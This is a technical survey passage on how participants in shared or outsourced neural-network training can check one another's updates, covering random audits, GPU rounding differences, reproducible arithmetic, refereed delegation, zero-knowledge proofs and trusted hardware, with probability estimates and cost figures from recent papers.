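An audit exposes a false update only if the draw selects its sender as a target and assigns it an honest validator. With m validators among n participants, a share δ of whom are dishonest, the probability is about

p = m(1 − δ) / n

With two validators among 16 participants, 7 of them dishonest, the probability p of catching a false update is 2 × (9/16) / 16, or 7.0% (7.5% if we account for participants never validating themselves). An attacker who sends a single false update has a 93% chance of escaping. One who keeps cheating sends an average of 1/p, or about 14, false updates before the group bans it.

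Waiting between attacks does not improve these odds. A participant that cheats every tenth step lasts about 140 steps instead of 14, but still gets only 14 false updates into the run. In the CIFAR-10 tests, attacks at every tenth step lasted about ten times as long and did less damage at their peak. One validator was enough to defeat all of them.

If all seven attackers cheat constantly, the same odds imply that removing them takes about 19 steps on average with two validators and 37 with one. For the run with 64 machines, the odds imply about 50 steps, but the measured removal time was 100 to 150 steps, longer than random selection alone would suggest.

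To catch a participant that cheats k times with probability P, the group needs 1 − (1 − p)^k to be at least P. The share of participants that must serve as validators in each step is then

m/n ≥ (1 − (1 − P)^(1/k)) / (1 − δ)

The table shows the result for a 95% chance of detection when 7 of 16 participants are dishonest.

| False updates sent | Required chance of detection per update | Share of participants validating |
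|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Impossible with one validator per update |
| 10 | 26% | 46% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.53% |

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of k false updates, validators must check a share of roughly 3 / (k(1 − δ)) of all updates when k is large, where δ is the fraction of validators who are accomplices. If only one update is false, checking every update once is not enough, because the validator is an accomplice in seven cases out of sixteen. Reaching 95% would then take four validators per update, which is close to PeerReview's full replay.

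In a run like Covenant-72B, the group might audit one of 20 updates per round. If 30% of participants were dishonest, a persistent cheat would have a 3.5% chance of being caught each round and would last 29 rounds on average, or about ten hours. This assumes that the auditor can obtain the audited participant's private state.

Random audits are therefore well suited to the slow attacks that defeat robust aggregation, in which colluders push the model in the same direction for thousands of rounds. Gorbunov and colleagues proved that the number of rounds needed to bring the gradient down to length ε is of order

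LΔ/ε² + LΔσ²/(nε⁴) + nδσ²/(mε²)

where L limits how quickly the gradient can change, Δ is the initial excess loss and σ² measures the gradient noise. Only the last term depends on the attackers. As ε shrinks, it grows more slowly than the middle term, so in a long, accurate run the attackers cost almost nothing. Robust rules without memory cannot achieve this. BTARD can because each attacker gets only a limited number of false updates before its ban.

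The theorem requires that at most about 10% of participants be Byzantine, far fewer than in the experiments. It also assumes that everyone knows how many are attacking in each round. Without this knowledge, the last term is n times larger. In that version of the proof, the participants take the plain average without clipping and rely on the distance check and the bans. The theorem concerns the training loss, so it does not rule out a backdoor that needs only a few updates.

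### Duplicating all the work

Giving every task to several participants protects better within each round but takes much more computation. DRACO, one of the schemes that Konstantinidis and colleagues review, recovers the exact gradient despite q attackers by using the minimum of 2q + 1 copies of each task. With 7 attackers among 16 participants, each task is done 15 times, so the whole group does about as much useful work as one machine.

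A successor called DETOX needs fewer copies because it does not require an exact result. Small groups of participants settle each task by majority vote, and a robust rule then combines the groups' answers. The guarantees require that attackers are assigned to groups at random and make up less than one fortieth of the participants. In groups of three, two attackers who get into the same group control its vote, and Konstantinidis and colleagues have constructed attacks of this kind that make DETOX fail.

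Their own method, with one task for every possible group, would need 560 tasks per step for 16 participants and three copies, which requires very large batches. A variant for weaker attackers, Aspis+, needs far fewer tasks. For seven participants, A to G, it uses only seven, arranged so that any two participants have exactly one in common:

ABC, ADG, AEF, BDF, BEG, CDE, CFG

The server renumbers the participants at random in every step, so an attacker soon disagrees with many others. In tests, Aspis+ identified all attackers within about five steps, provided the attackers were chosen at random and had limited ability to collude.

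All these schemes rely on a trusted server that holds the data, and doing each computation three times cuts the group's useful work to a third. BTARD needs no such server and used at most an eighth of its computing power for validation in the CIFAR-10 tests. The trade-off is that a persistent attacker will get about 14 false updates into the run.

### Newer audit schemes

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply random audits to a single company or researcher who trains a model for someone else. In Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, a provider fine-tunes a language model and seals its records of all N steps before the client draws s of them for replay. If k steps are false, the client hits at least one with probability

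1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 10 replays out of 200 steps, the probability is 5% for one false step, 23% for five and 41% for ten.

Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by sampling more often from steps with unusual changes in the loss or the weights. When the provider had used a wrong step size, this cut the time needed for an audit with a 90% chance of success by 49% in one setting and 67% in another. When the provider had skipped updates, the audit took 38% longer than with uniform sampling, because the skipped steps did not look unusual. To set the number of samples, they also had to know which steps were false, which a real auditor would not know. A dishonest provider who knows the sampling criteria can also report values that look normal.

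In a shared run, the same formula applies to the local steps within a round. An auditor that replays 3 of 30 steps has a 10% chance of finding a single false step, and an 89% chance of finding at least one if fifteen are false. But sampling saves little computation unless the participant saved its intermediate states. Without them, an auditor checking the twentieth step has to repeat the first 19 as well.

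*SciCheck* (2026) uses similar spot checks to verify that a researcher really trained a model. If a share s of the run's segments is fabricated, the run passes k checks with probability at most (1 − s)^k. For ten checks, this bound is 35% when a tenth of the run is fabricated, but only 0.1% when half of it is. In tests on one small network, ten checks missed every fabricated segment in 47% of runs, although the exact calculation gives 30%.

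Auditors, too, have reasons to skip work. *SEDULity* (2025), a design for a blockchain whose members train models, describes how verifiers save money by approving everything without checking when cheating is rare, which then encourages more cheating. BTARD is also vulnerable, because an approval looks the same whether or not the validator did the work. In SEDULity, trainers hide secret markers in their work, and a verifier earns a reward for reporting the right marker, which it can normally find only by repeating the computation. A group could use such markers to measure how many of its validators do the checks.

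*PoCQ* (2026) assigns auditors based on the hash of the previous block in a blockchain, so everyone can verify the assignment and no participant can choose its own auditors. This avoids BTARD's joint draw. However, if the block is public before participants commit to their updates, colluders can look up their auditors first and cheat only when all of those auditors are accomplices.

### What BTARD assumes

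BTARD works only with public data. *OPFL* (2026) proposes an audit for private records. Participants commit to their data, and a committee checks randomly chosen updates using a cryptographic method that lets its members compute jointly on data none of them can see. The committee can verify that an update follows from the committed records, but not that the records are genuine.

The honest participants must also be in the majority. A dishonest majority could use the mutual removal rule to remove one honest participant per attacker until no honest participants were left. It could not frame anyone through an accusation, because every honest participant recomputes the gradient for itself. In the basic protocol, participants can be removed, but new ones cannot join.

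Finally, an honest validator must compute exactly the same gradient as the honest participant it checks, because the group compares hashes, which differ if even one bit of the gradient differs. The 16 machines in the first ALBERT-large runs all had the same type of GPU, but in a group with mixed hardware, a rounding difference in the last digit of one gradient value could get an honest participant banned.

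## Why honest recomputations differ and how to make them match

Two honest participants can compute slightly different gradients from the same weights, batch and program, because computers round the result of every addition and different GPUs add numbers in different orders.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Neural networks train with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three. Adding 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 can then give two results:

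(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 = 1.00 + 0.004 = 1.00

1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.00 + 0.008 = 1.01

Rounding removes each small number separately in the first line, but in the second line their sum is large enough to change the last digit.

Numbers with 32 bits keep about seven significant digits, but the order of addition can still change the result. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) adds 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic and then rounds the sum to 16 bits. One order gives 23.390625 and another gives 23.375. The exact sum lies almost halfway between these neighbouring 16-bit numbers, so a tiny difference in the 32-bit sum changes which way it rounds.

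### Differences between GPUs

Training consists mostly of matrix multiplications, in which every output is a long sum of products. A GPU splits each sum among many parallel threads. Where it splits the sum depends on its compute units and caches, and on which of several implementations the software library selects for matrices of that shape. In some programs, threads add their partial results to a shared total in the order in which they finish, so even the same GPU can give different results from one run to the next. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a driver update can also change the bits of the result, because the driver sometimes translates a program into machine code as it loads.

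Honest recomputations can also differ for reasons besides the order of addition. Some processors round once when calculating a × b + c, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same random seed can also produce different numbers on different GPUs.

Standard software settings can make training results reproducible on one type of GPU, but not across different types. Srivastava and colleagues trained an image classifier and fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on three types of NVIDIA GPU, using the same seed and software. Repeated runs on the same type matched exactly. Across types, the weights drifted steadily apart because each step started from slightly different weights and added new rounding differences. The average distance between the final weights was still only 1.1, compared with 133 between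 runs that processed the same data in different orders.

The gap can be much wider at low precision. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with eight billion weights in a 4-bit format on an AMD GPU and separately on an NVIDIA GPU, using each vendor's own software. The two GPUs' losses differed from the first step onward. On web text, the median difference over 200 steps was 0.75% and the largest was 13.3%.

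Compression can magnify a small difference further. When participants send only their largest values, as in Covenant-72B, a rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied values makes the cutoff.

### Exact comparison or tolerance

In a group with mixed hardware, BTARD's hash comparison would trigger false accusations. Honest participants would also get different results when they recomputed the accused's gradient, so they could disagree about whom to ban.

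Comparing hashes shows whether two gradients are identical, but not how much they differ. The group could compare the gradient values and accept small differences, but the tolerance must cover the drift between honest machines over all the work under audit, such as 30 local steps. A dishonest participant can compute the correct update and add an error just below the limit, in the same direction every round, as in the slow attacks on robust aggregation. A tolerance would also hide many silent hardware errors, which are mostly small.

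Attackers have exploited such a tolerance before. Srivastava and colleagues cite successful forgeries against proof-of-learning, an earlier protocol in which a verifier repeats parts of a training run and accepts weights close enough to the originals.

### Fixing the order of operations

The most direct remedy is to make every machine add in the same order. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, describe RepOps, a library from the company Gensyn that does this. Each entry of a matrix product is

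C[i][j] = A[i][1] · B[1][j] + A[i][2] · B[2][j] + … + A[i][K] · B[K][j]

The entries of a matrix product do not depend on one another, so a GPU can compute thousands of them at once in any order. Within each entry, RepOps adds the K products one after another, always from first to last. This leaves some of the GPU's capacity unused, especially when the matrices are small and there are few entries to compute in parallel.

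On an A100 data-centre GPU, training a Llama model with one billion weights took 67% longer than with standard software. On the older T4, it took 374% longer. Training DistilBERT, which has only 66 million weights, took 312% longer on the A100. The 2025 version supported only 32-bit arithmetic and one GPU per participant. Arun and colleagues left the order in which several GPUs combine their results for future work.

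### Logging rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues let each GPU add numbers in its own order. The trainer computes in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds the results to 32 bits after every layer, in both the forward and backward passes. Differences between GPUs usually affect only the last digits of a 64-bit number, so rounding removes most of them.

Rounding fails to make two results match when they fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, if both parties round to two decimals, the trainer's 2.34501 becomes 2.35, while the auditor's 2.34499 becomes 2.34. To prevent this, the trainer logs that it rounded up, and the auditor rounds up too.

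If the auditor copied every rounding decision the trainer made, it would introduce new errors. Suppose the trainer gets 2.34001 and the auditor gets 2.33999. Both should round to 2.34. The trainer rounds down, but an auditor who also rounded down would get 2.33. The trainer therefore logs "ignore" whenever its result is very close to the rounded value.

With these logs, all pairs of the three GPU types produced identical weights. Arun and colleagues report that training GPT-2, which they describe as having 1.5 billion weights, took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as normal and produced 18 MB of log per step. According to the original paper, the model had only 117 million weights. The range of 1.2 to 1.4 is the trainer's slowdown across both test models. For GPT-2, a step took the trainer 11 seconds instead of 8, or 1.4 times as long, and took the auditor 13.5 seconds, or 1.7 times as long. The baseline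 is a run without rounding or disk writes, so these ratios may leave out the slowdown from 64-bit arithmetic itself, which is very slow on many GPUs. The log took up 18 MB per step only with compression and coarser rounding; with ordinary 32-bit rounding it was 20 MB.

The log grows with the number of intermediate results, and so with the number of tokens. Each GPT-2 step processed 512 tokens and logged about 35 kB per token. At that rate, one participant's 11.8 million tokens in a round of Covenant-72B would produce a log of roughly 415 GB, about 200 times the size of the participant's compressed update. The real log would be much larger, because a model with 72 billion weights has far more intermediate results per token. Nearly all of it would go unused, as in the GPT-2 run, where the auditor had to correct only about 21 values per step.

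A dishonest trainer could also choose convenient rounding directions. If n values lie close enough to a boundary, the trainer can choose among 2ⁿ sets of results that would all pass the audit. Srivastava and colleagues consider this too limited to plant an arbitrary backdoor, but leave a full analysis to future work. The auditor should at least check that its own value is also near a boundary before following the log. The published correction rule lacks this check, so false log entries could also shift values that are not near a boundary by one unit in the last digit.

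Arun and colleagues also object that differences between GPUs are not guaranteed to stay within the extra digits. The method leaves little room for savings from low precision, and Srivastava and colleagues did not test it on distributed training.

### Error bounds for each operation

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) allows results to differ within a set limit for each operator, a single step of the calculation such as a matrix multiplication. When two parties disagree by more than the limits allow, they narrow the dispute to one operator whose inputs they agree on, so rounding differences from earlier operators no longer matter.

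One limit comes from theory. For a sum of n numbers, the rounding error satisfies

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γ · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), with γ = ku / (1 − ku)

where k = n − 1 is the number of additions and u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. This covers the worst case, in which all the errors point the same way. A probabilistic version, which holds with at least 99.93% confidence, replaces γ with about 4u√k. For 10,000 additions, the worst-case factor is 0.0006 and the probabilistic one 0.000024, or 25 times smaller.

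The other limit comes from measurements. Yao and colleagues ran each model on four types of NVIDIA GPU with 50 inputs, recorded how much each operator's results differed, and multiplied the largest differences by three to set the limits. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. Applying the measured limits requires a committee with an honest majority, whose members repeat the disputed operator and vote.

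Yao and colleagues tested how much room the limits leave an attacker by simulating one who adds small errors throughout the calculation to change the model's answer. With the measured limits, none of the 1,250 attacks on each model succeeded, and none of 1,000 honest runs caused a dispute. With the probabilistic bounds, up to 2.4% of attacks succeeded on Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, depending on how unlikely the target answer was. With the worst-case bounds, up to 12.6% of attacks succeeded on Qwen3-8B and up to 58.6% on BERT-large, an older language model.

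TAO keeps the GPU vendors' fast software, and its settings slowed Qwen3-8B by only 0.3%. However, these experiments cover only inference, the use of a finished model, where an attacker has to change an answer within one forward pass. In training, the permitted error enters the weights and the next step builds on it, so an attacker can spread the damage over thousands of steps. The failure of the simulated attacks is therefore only weak evidence that the same limits would protect a training run.

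### Reproducible training by late 2026

RepOps now works across several GPUs and in lower precision. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used it in *OPEN-1B* to train a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, which took 29.5 days on 48 H100 GPUs. Most matrix multiplications used 8-bit whole numbers, and the rest of the model used 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. The GPUs combined their gradients in a fixed order, which an auditor can repeat on one device by doing each GPU's work in turn. Anyone with a supported NVIDIA GPU, Apple GPU or CPU can replay any step and compare the result bit for bit.

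The speed of this version, without hashing, was as follows:

| Software | Tokens per second on 8 GPUs | Tokens per second on 48 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| RepOps, 8-bit | 42,100 | 217,500 |

RepOps was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than standard software in 8-bit arithmetic, and up to 12.2 times slower in 16-bit. The 67% figure from 2025 is much lower partly because that comparison used 32-bit software on both sides. Hashing the full training state added about six seconds to every step, or 21% of the total time on 48 GPUs. The run demonstrated replay on different hardware but not training on a mixture of GPU types, because all the training machines had the same type.

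Rhyner and colleagues take another approach and make the order irrelevant. In their 4-bit format, called MXFP4, every number is a small whole number times a power of two. The products aₖbₖ in a sum are therefore whole numbers in a common unit. A 32-bit floating-point number can hold any whole number up to 2²⁴, about 16.8 million, without rounding. If

|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … + |a_K b_K| < 2²⁴

then no partial sum needs rounding, and every order gives the same answer. On web text, 24 bits were enough for 99.2% of the matrix-multiplication results. Their system, CertiSum, checks the condition with quick estimates and recomputes doubtful results exactly. It goes straight to exact methods for operations that would rarely pass.

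Fixing the order alone would not be enough at 4-bit precision, because GPU vendors round intermediate results differently. In tests of 200 steps, CertiSum produced identical weights and optimizer states on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. On AMD, the results also stayed the same when the researchers changed the number of GPUs or how they divided the work. With larger batches, CertiSum took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than ordinary 4-bit training but was at least as fast as 16-bit training.

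### Options for a mixed-hardware run

None of these systems has yet supported a large training run on mixed hardware. RepOps comes closest in function. Using it to audit one update per round of Covenant-72B would take little extra computation, but all participants would have to run its slow software all the time, because a replay can match only if the original followed the same order of operations. The run's 6,190 rounds contained about 86 days of computation. Slowed down by a factor of 5.2, they would take more than 14 months, although the larger matrices of a bigger model might reduce the slowdown.

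CertiSum's overhead looks more manageable for participants whose GPUs support its 4-bit format, such as the B200s used in Covenant-72B. However, its longest published test ran for only 200 steps on at most four GPUs and did not include local steps or compressed updates. Combining updates from different participants should be easier to reproduce, because each weight has at most 20 values to add and everyone can add them in an agreed order.

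For now, the option with the least overhead is to have each participant audited by others with the same type of GPU, the same software and the same division of work. Rhyner and colleagues cite an overhead of 2% for the deterministic mode of Megatron Core, a widely used training library, under such fixed conditions. Yang and colleagues describe how DeepSeek made the training software for its V4 model deterministic, partly by replacing NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication library. Software versions would need close control. For example, Gensyn warns that version 0.8.0 of its tool for reproducible inference may not reproduce some results from earlier versions.

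Matching auditors by hardware also weakens random selection. A participant with a rare GPU may have no suitable auditor, and colluders could all choose the same uncommon GPU to audit one another. The group would have to exclude GPU types with too few independent owners, or pay for trusted auditors who have them.

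## Referees, cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

If honest machines always produce identical results, two machines that disagree cannot both be right. Finding out which one is wrong takes far less work than repeating the whole computation. Refereed delegation uses this fact. Several parties run the same program, and if their results differ, a referee with little computing power decides who erred. Arun and colleagues developed RepOps, a library for reproducible arithmetic, to make refereed delegation possible for neural networks, and Verde, a procedure for settling the disputes.

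### How Verde settles a dispute

A client specifies the initial weights, the training data and the settings, and has two trainers run the same program. If both return the same model, the client accepts it. If the models differ, the trainers must have started some step in the same state and finished it in different states.

The trainers could find it by hashing their state after every step, but for a model with eight billion weights, hashing the weights and optimizer state once took about 15 seconds. They therefore save only a few checkpoints and add more where they disagree. Suppose a run has 8,000 steps and each trainer saves 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps:

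1. Both trainers send the referee their 20 hashes. These match up to step 4,800 and differ at step 5,200.
2. Both repeat the 400 steps in between and hash their state every 20 steps. The hashes match up to step 5,020 and differ at step 5,040.
3. Both repeat these 20 steps and hash every state. The hashes match after step 5,036 and differ after step 5,037.

Each trainer has repeated 420 steps, or 5.25% of the run. With N checkpoints per level, the repeated share is at most

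1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

which is 5.3% for 20 checkpoints and 1.0% for 100. More checkpoints take more storage. For a model with eight billion 32-bit weights, 20 copies of the weights alone fill 640 GB and 100 copies fill 3.2 TB. AdamW's running averages triple both figures.

The referee could now repeat step 5,037, but it would need the full checkpoint and enough memory to train the model. Instead, the trainers break the step down into operators, such as single matrix multiplications, covering the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer's update. For each operator, they record what it does, where its inputs come from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The checkpoint hash that each trainer sent earlier is the Merkle root of these records, so neither trainer can change its account now. The referee finds the first record on which they differ and asks both to reveal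 it. There are three possibilities:

- **Different operations or connections.** The referee looks up the right one in the client's description of the model.
- **Different inputs.** All earlier records match, so the correct input hash is already in one of them or in the starting checkpoint. Only the honest trainer can show that its hash is there.
- **Different outputs from the same inputs.** The referee recomputes this one operator.

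Even the largest matrix multiplications can be split into pieces that need only a few dozen megabytes of memory. Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the resources required to run the model.

### One honest trainer is enough

If at least one trainer is honest, the referee accepts the honest trainer's result and obtains proof against every trainer that returned a different one. Tolerating q dishonest trainers therefore takes q + 1 copies of the work, whereas a majority vote takes 2q + 1.

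If all the trainers are dishonest and return different results, the referee exposes all but one of them and accepts the last one's false result. If they all return the same false result, no dispute arises. Arun and colleagues therefore want trainers that are unlikely to collude or share a fault, which they might do if they all rented machines in the same data centre.

The client pays for at least twice the computation even if nobody cheats, and reproducible arithmetic slows each copy down. Arun and colleagues measured a 67% slowdown for a model with one billion weights, which makes two copies cost 3.3 times as much as one ordinary run. They expected the total to stay below ten times the cost of an ordinary run, but the later OPEN-1B run was slowed by a factor of 5.2 to 6.8, which would raise it to 10 to 14 times.

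### Disputes about a single update

In a shared run, participants work on different examples, so nobody has a second result to compare with a suspicious update. A randomly chosen auditor can produce one by repeating the computation, as in BTARD, and the group repeats only a small share of the work overall.

With Verde's procedure, checking an accusation in BTARD could take much less computation. At present, every participant has to recompute the accused's entire gradient. With Verde, the accuser and the accused would narrow their disagreement to a single operator, and everyone else would recompute only that operator. All participants could act as referees, so the group would not have to trust any one of them. The signed hashes, the disputed record and the operator's inputs would serve as evidence, and they would be small enough to keep.

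Arun and colleagues designed Verde for a complete run specified by a client, who supplies the starting state, so some parts would have to change for collaborative training. A participant starts each round from the shared weights and its private optimizer state and error-feedback buffer. The group must hold the participant to the hashes it logged at the end of the previous round. Otherwise, the participant could invent a starting state that justifies a false update.

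The list of operators must extend to the message the participant sends. In a run like Covenant-72B, it would have to include the choice of examples, the compression and the change to the buffer, and the last operator's output would have to match the signed hash of the update. Otherwise, a participant could train correctly and then send something else.

The checkpoints would also need a different schedule. At the 87 seconds per hash estimated earlier for Covenant-72B, hashing the state after each of the 30 local steps would take about 43 minutes, more than twice as long as the training itself. It would be faster to log only the start and end of each round and repeat the round if a dispute arises. During the repeat, the two parties could first hash every sixth step, then rerun the disputed group of six and hash every step. Each party would repeat 36 steps in total, which would take nearly 40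 minutes including hashing, or about as long as two rounds.

The group also needs a deadline for answers, because an accused participant could otherwise stall the search by not answering. As in BTARD, no dispute arises if the auditor is an accomplice.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Replay and refereed delegation both require someone else to have the participant's data. With a zero-knowledge proof, a participant (the prover) can convince others (the verifiers) that it computed its update correctly without showing them the data. The statement it proves has roughly this form:

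*I know a dataset with hash c, and all the intermediate values, such that the agreed program turns the weights with hash h₀ into the weights with hash h₁.*

Checking the proof takes seconds or less, and nobody has to repeat the training. A hospital could prove that it computed its update correctly from the records it committed to, but not that those records are genuine.

Most of the work in training consists of long sums of products. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check such a sum without adding it up. Suppose the prover claims that f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy adds up to 11 over the four combinations in which x and y are 0 or 1:

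1. The prover adds up over y and sends g(x) = 2 + 7x. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 2 + 9 = 11.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5, and computes g(5) = 37.
3. The prover sends h(y) = f(5, y) = 11 + 15y. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 11 + 26 = 37.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 4, and checks that h(4) and f(5, 4) are both 71.

A prover who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false g. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so at a random x the false g almost certainly gives a wrong value. The prover then has to send a false h to match it, and the last check shows that the claim is false. With four terms this saves no work, but a sum of a billion terms takes only about 30 rounds.

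In a proof of training, f represents the matrices of the neural network. The prover commits to these matrices beforehand, then proves the value of f at the random point without revealing the rest. For functions that are not sums of products, such as exponentials, the prover shows that every input-output pair appears in a public table. The calculations use integers modulo a large prime, so rounding does not affect the proof.

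### What the proofs cost

Proving takes much longer than training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the prover has to account for every intermediate value and works with numbers of 31 to 256 bits, whereas GPUs are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers quickly.

Arun and colleagues estimate that cryptographic proofs take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original computation alone. As an example, they say one training step takes about 15 minutes to prove for a network with 125 million weights. They cite *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), but that paper tested an image classifier with only 10 million weights, and its preprint reports 22 minutes per step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also gives about 15 minutes for this classifier.

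Two systems handle language models by proving only LoRA, a limited form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, so there are far fewer updates to prove. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved steps on one example at a time, for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports shorter times, using two to four GPUs.

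| System | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | A full training step, 10 million weights | 22 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| Liao and colleagues | A LoRA step, 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 seconds for commitments | 1.9 to 3.7 seconds |
| Akgül and colleagues | A LoRA step, size of model not reported | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds | Under 0.2 seconds for a whole run |

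Xia and colleagues could find no model size for the last row, so it does not show that proving became several times faster within a year. Akgül and colleagues also replaced some functions with approximations, and their proof accepts any result within a set tolerance. As with tolerances in replay, a dishonest participant can alter the result within that tolerance and still pass.

Xia and colleagues estimate that the proofs of Liao and colleagues take about 1,000 times as long as the training step. If the same factor applied to a round of Covenant-72B, proving 20 minutes of work would take about two weeks on the same hardware. The real factor would probably be higher, because participants in that run train all the weights.

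Proving only some steps saves work. Akgül and colleagues simulated a federated run with 200 participants in which the coordinator verified 10% of the steps in each round. The coordinator had a more than 99% chance of detecting participants that had changed their step size within two rounds. A participant that falsified a single step would still have about a 90% chance of escaping detection.

In the scheme by Liang and colleagues, the trainer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts them. The trainer does not have to prove anything about the training itself, and the work required does not depend on how long the training was. However, the proof does not show who contributed what.

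### A plan for overhead below ten percent

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a system that would add only 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights. It would achieve this by proving small random samples of the computation:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes hashes of the program, the dataset and the initial weights.
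2. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer in every step. Devices that the auditor has attached to the network hash the traffic between servers.
3. Once these hashes are fixed, the auditor picks steps, and individual numbers within them, at random.
4. The trainer repeats the chosen work on its GPUs. It then proves that the selected numbers match the hashes and follow from their inputs.

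Unlike the fine-tuning systems, this one would prove the floating-point calculation that the GPUs performed, including its rounding. Rounding rules out the usual algebraic shortcuts for matrix multiplication, so the auditor samples 4,605 entries of each result instead. If a share f of the entries is wrong, all the samples miss them with probability

(1 − f)^4605

The chance that the samples miss every wrong entry is about 10⁻²⁰ if 1% of the entries are wrong and about 1% if 0.1% are wrong. If only a few of several million entries are wrong, the samples will almost certainly miss them.

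Even with this sampling, proving one complete step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs. For a run of 100,000 steps, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues plan only ten such proofs, along with 10,600 smaller ones. They estimate that all these proofs would cost 0.33% of a $100 million training budget.

Most of the 2% to 10% overhead comes from making the training deterministic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured only this part, which slowed the training of a model with seven billion weights by 1.6% to 8.2% on eight GPUs. The rest is an estimate for an unbuilt system. Nobody has yet proved the backward pass of a full language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this proof the riskiest part of their plan, and they expect a working prototype to take about three years.

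The proposal hides the trainer's data and model design, but it is no better than ordinary random audits at catching rare faults. If the auditor samples 1,000 of 100,000 steps and 1% of the steps are false, the auditor has a 0.004% chance of missing them all, but if only one step is false, the chance of missing it is 99%.

The scheme proposed by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would also need major changes for a shared run over the internet. They leave training at several sites as an open problem, and their network devices cannot monitor traffic inside a server, where a participant with eight GPUs would normally do all its local training. Silent hardware errors are another difficulty, because an honest trainer usually cannot reproduce the faulty result it hashed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of this size and have no method yet for telling them apart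 from deliberate changes.

### Proof-of-learning

Earlier methods for checking samples of a training run used weaker rules. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, the trainer hands over intermediate checkpoints. According to Arun and colleagues, the verifier assumes that honest training changes the weights gradually, so it reruns the segments in which they changed most. It accepts small differences between its results and the trainer's to allow for rounding.

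Both choices help a forger, who can predict which segments the verifier will repeat, compute those honestly and invent the others. In the segments the verifier repeats, forged weights only have to be close to the correct ones. Arun and colleagues cite practical attacks that Fang and colleagues published in 2023, and consider the method suitable for low-value tasks at most. They judge a later variant the same way, in which the verifier tests whether each checkpoint has memorised the examples it was supposedly just trained on. BTARD's random draws and exact comparisons avoid both weaknesses of the original method.

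### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs a program the machine's owner cannot read or change. The processor signs a hash of the running program with an internal secret key certified by the manufacturer. This is called attestation. In a shared run, the protected program could train on the assigned examples and sign the resulting update. The other participants would check the manufacturer's certificate, compare the program's hash with that of the agreed version, and accept the update without repeating any of the training. Training Witnesses needs an attestation program that its owner cannot alter, and trusted hardware is another way to provide one.

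GPUs have offered such protection only since NVIDIA's H100 generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the GPU works with a protected processor in the host computer, and the two encrypt everything they exchange. The H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its direct connections to other GPUs. The next generation, which includes the B200s used in Covenant-72B, encrypts both.

The protection slows computation only slightly if the software is set up well. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared B200s with and without it on the same machine. Running a trained language model took 1% to 3% longer with careful settings, but standard software lost 30% to 40% of its speed. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field. Part of the slowdown comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs.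 Training on several GPUs may therefore slow down more, because the GPUs have to combine their gradients at every step.

At this price, trusted hardware would be by far the cheapest of these methods, but its security depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. In 2018, researchers used the Foreshadow attack to extract such keys from Intel processors. In 2025, the TEE.fail attack extracted them from newer Intel processors with the protection that Asad and Grunseid used for their host computer. It required physical access and a device costing less than 1,000 dollars. Guards and locked doors make such an attack difficult in a data centre, but in an open run, the suspect owns the machine and can take it apart. A participant with the key could produce valid-looking signatures for any update.

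Participants also have to trust the manufacturer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a handful of companies make such chips, which is a problem for countries that want to verify one another's training. They estimate that hardware designed specifically for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install.

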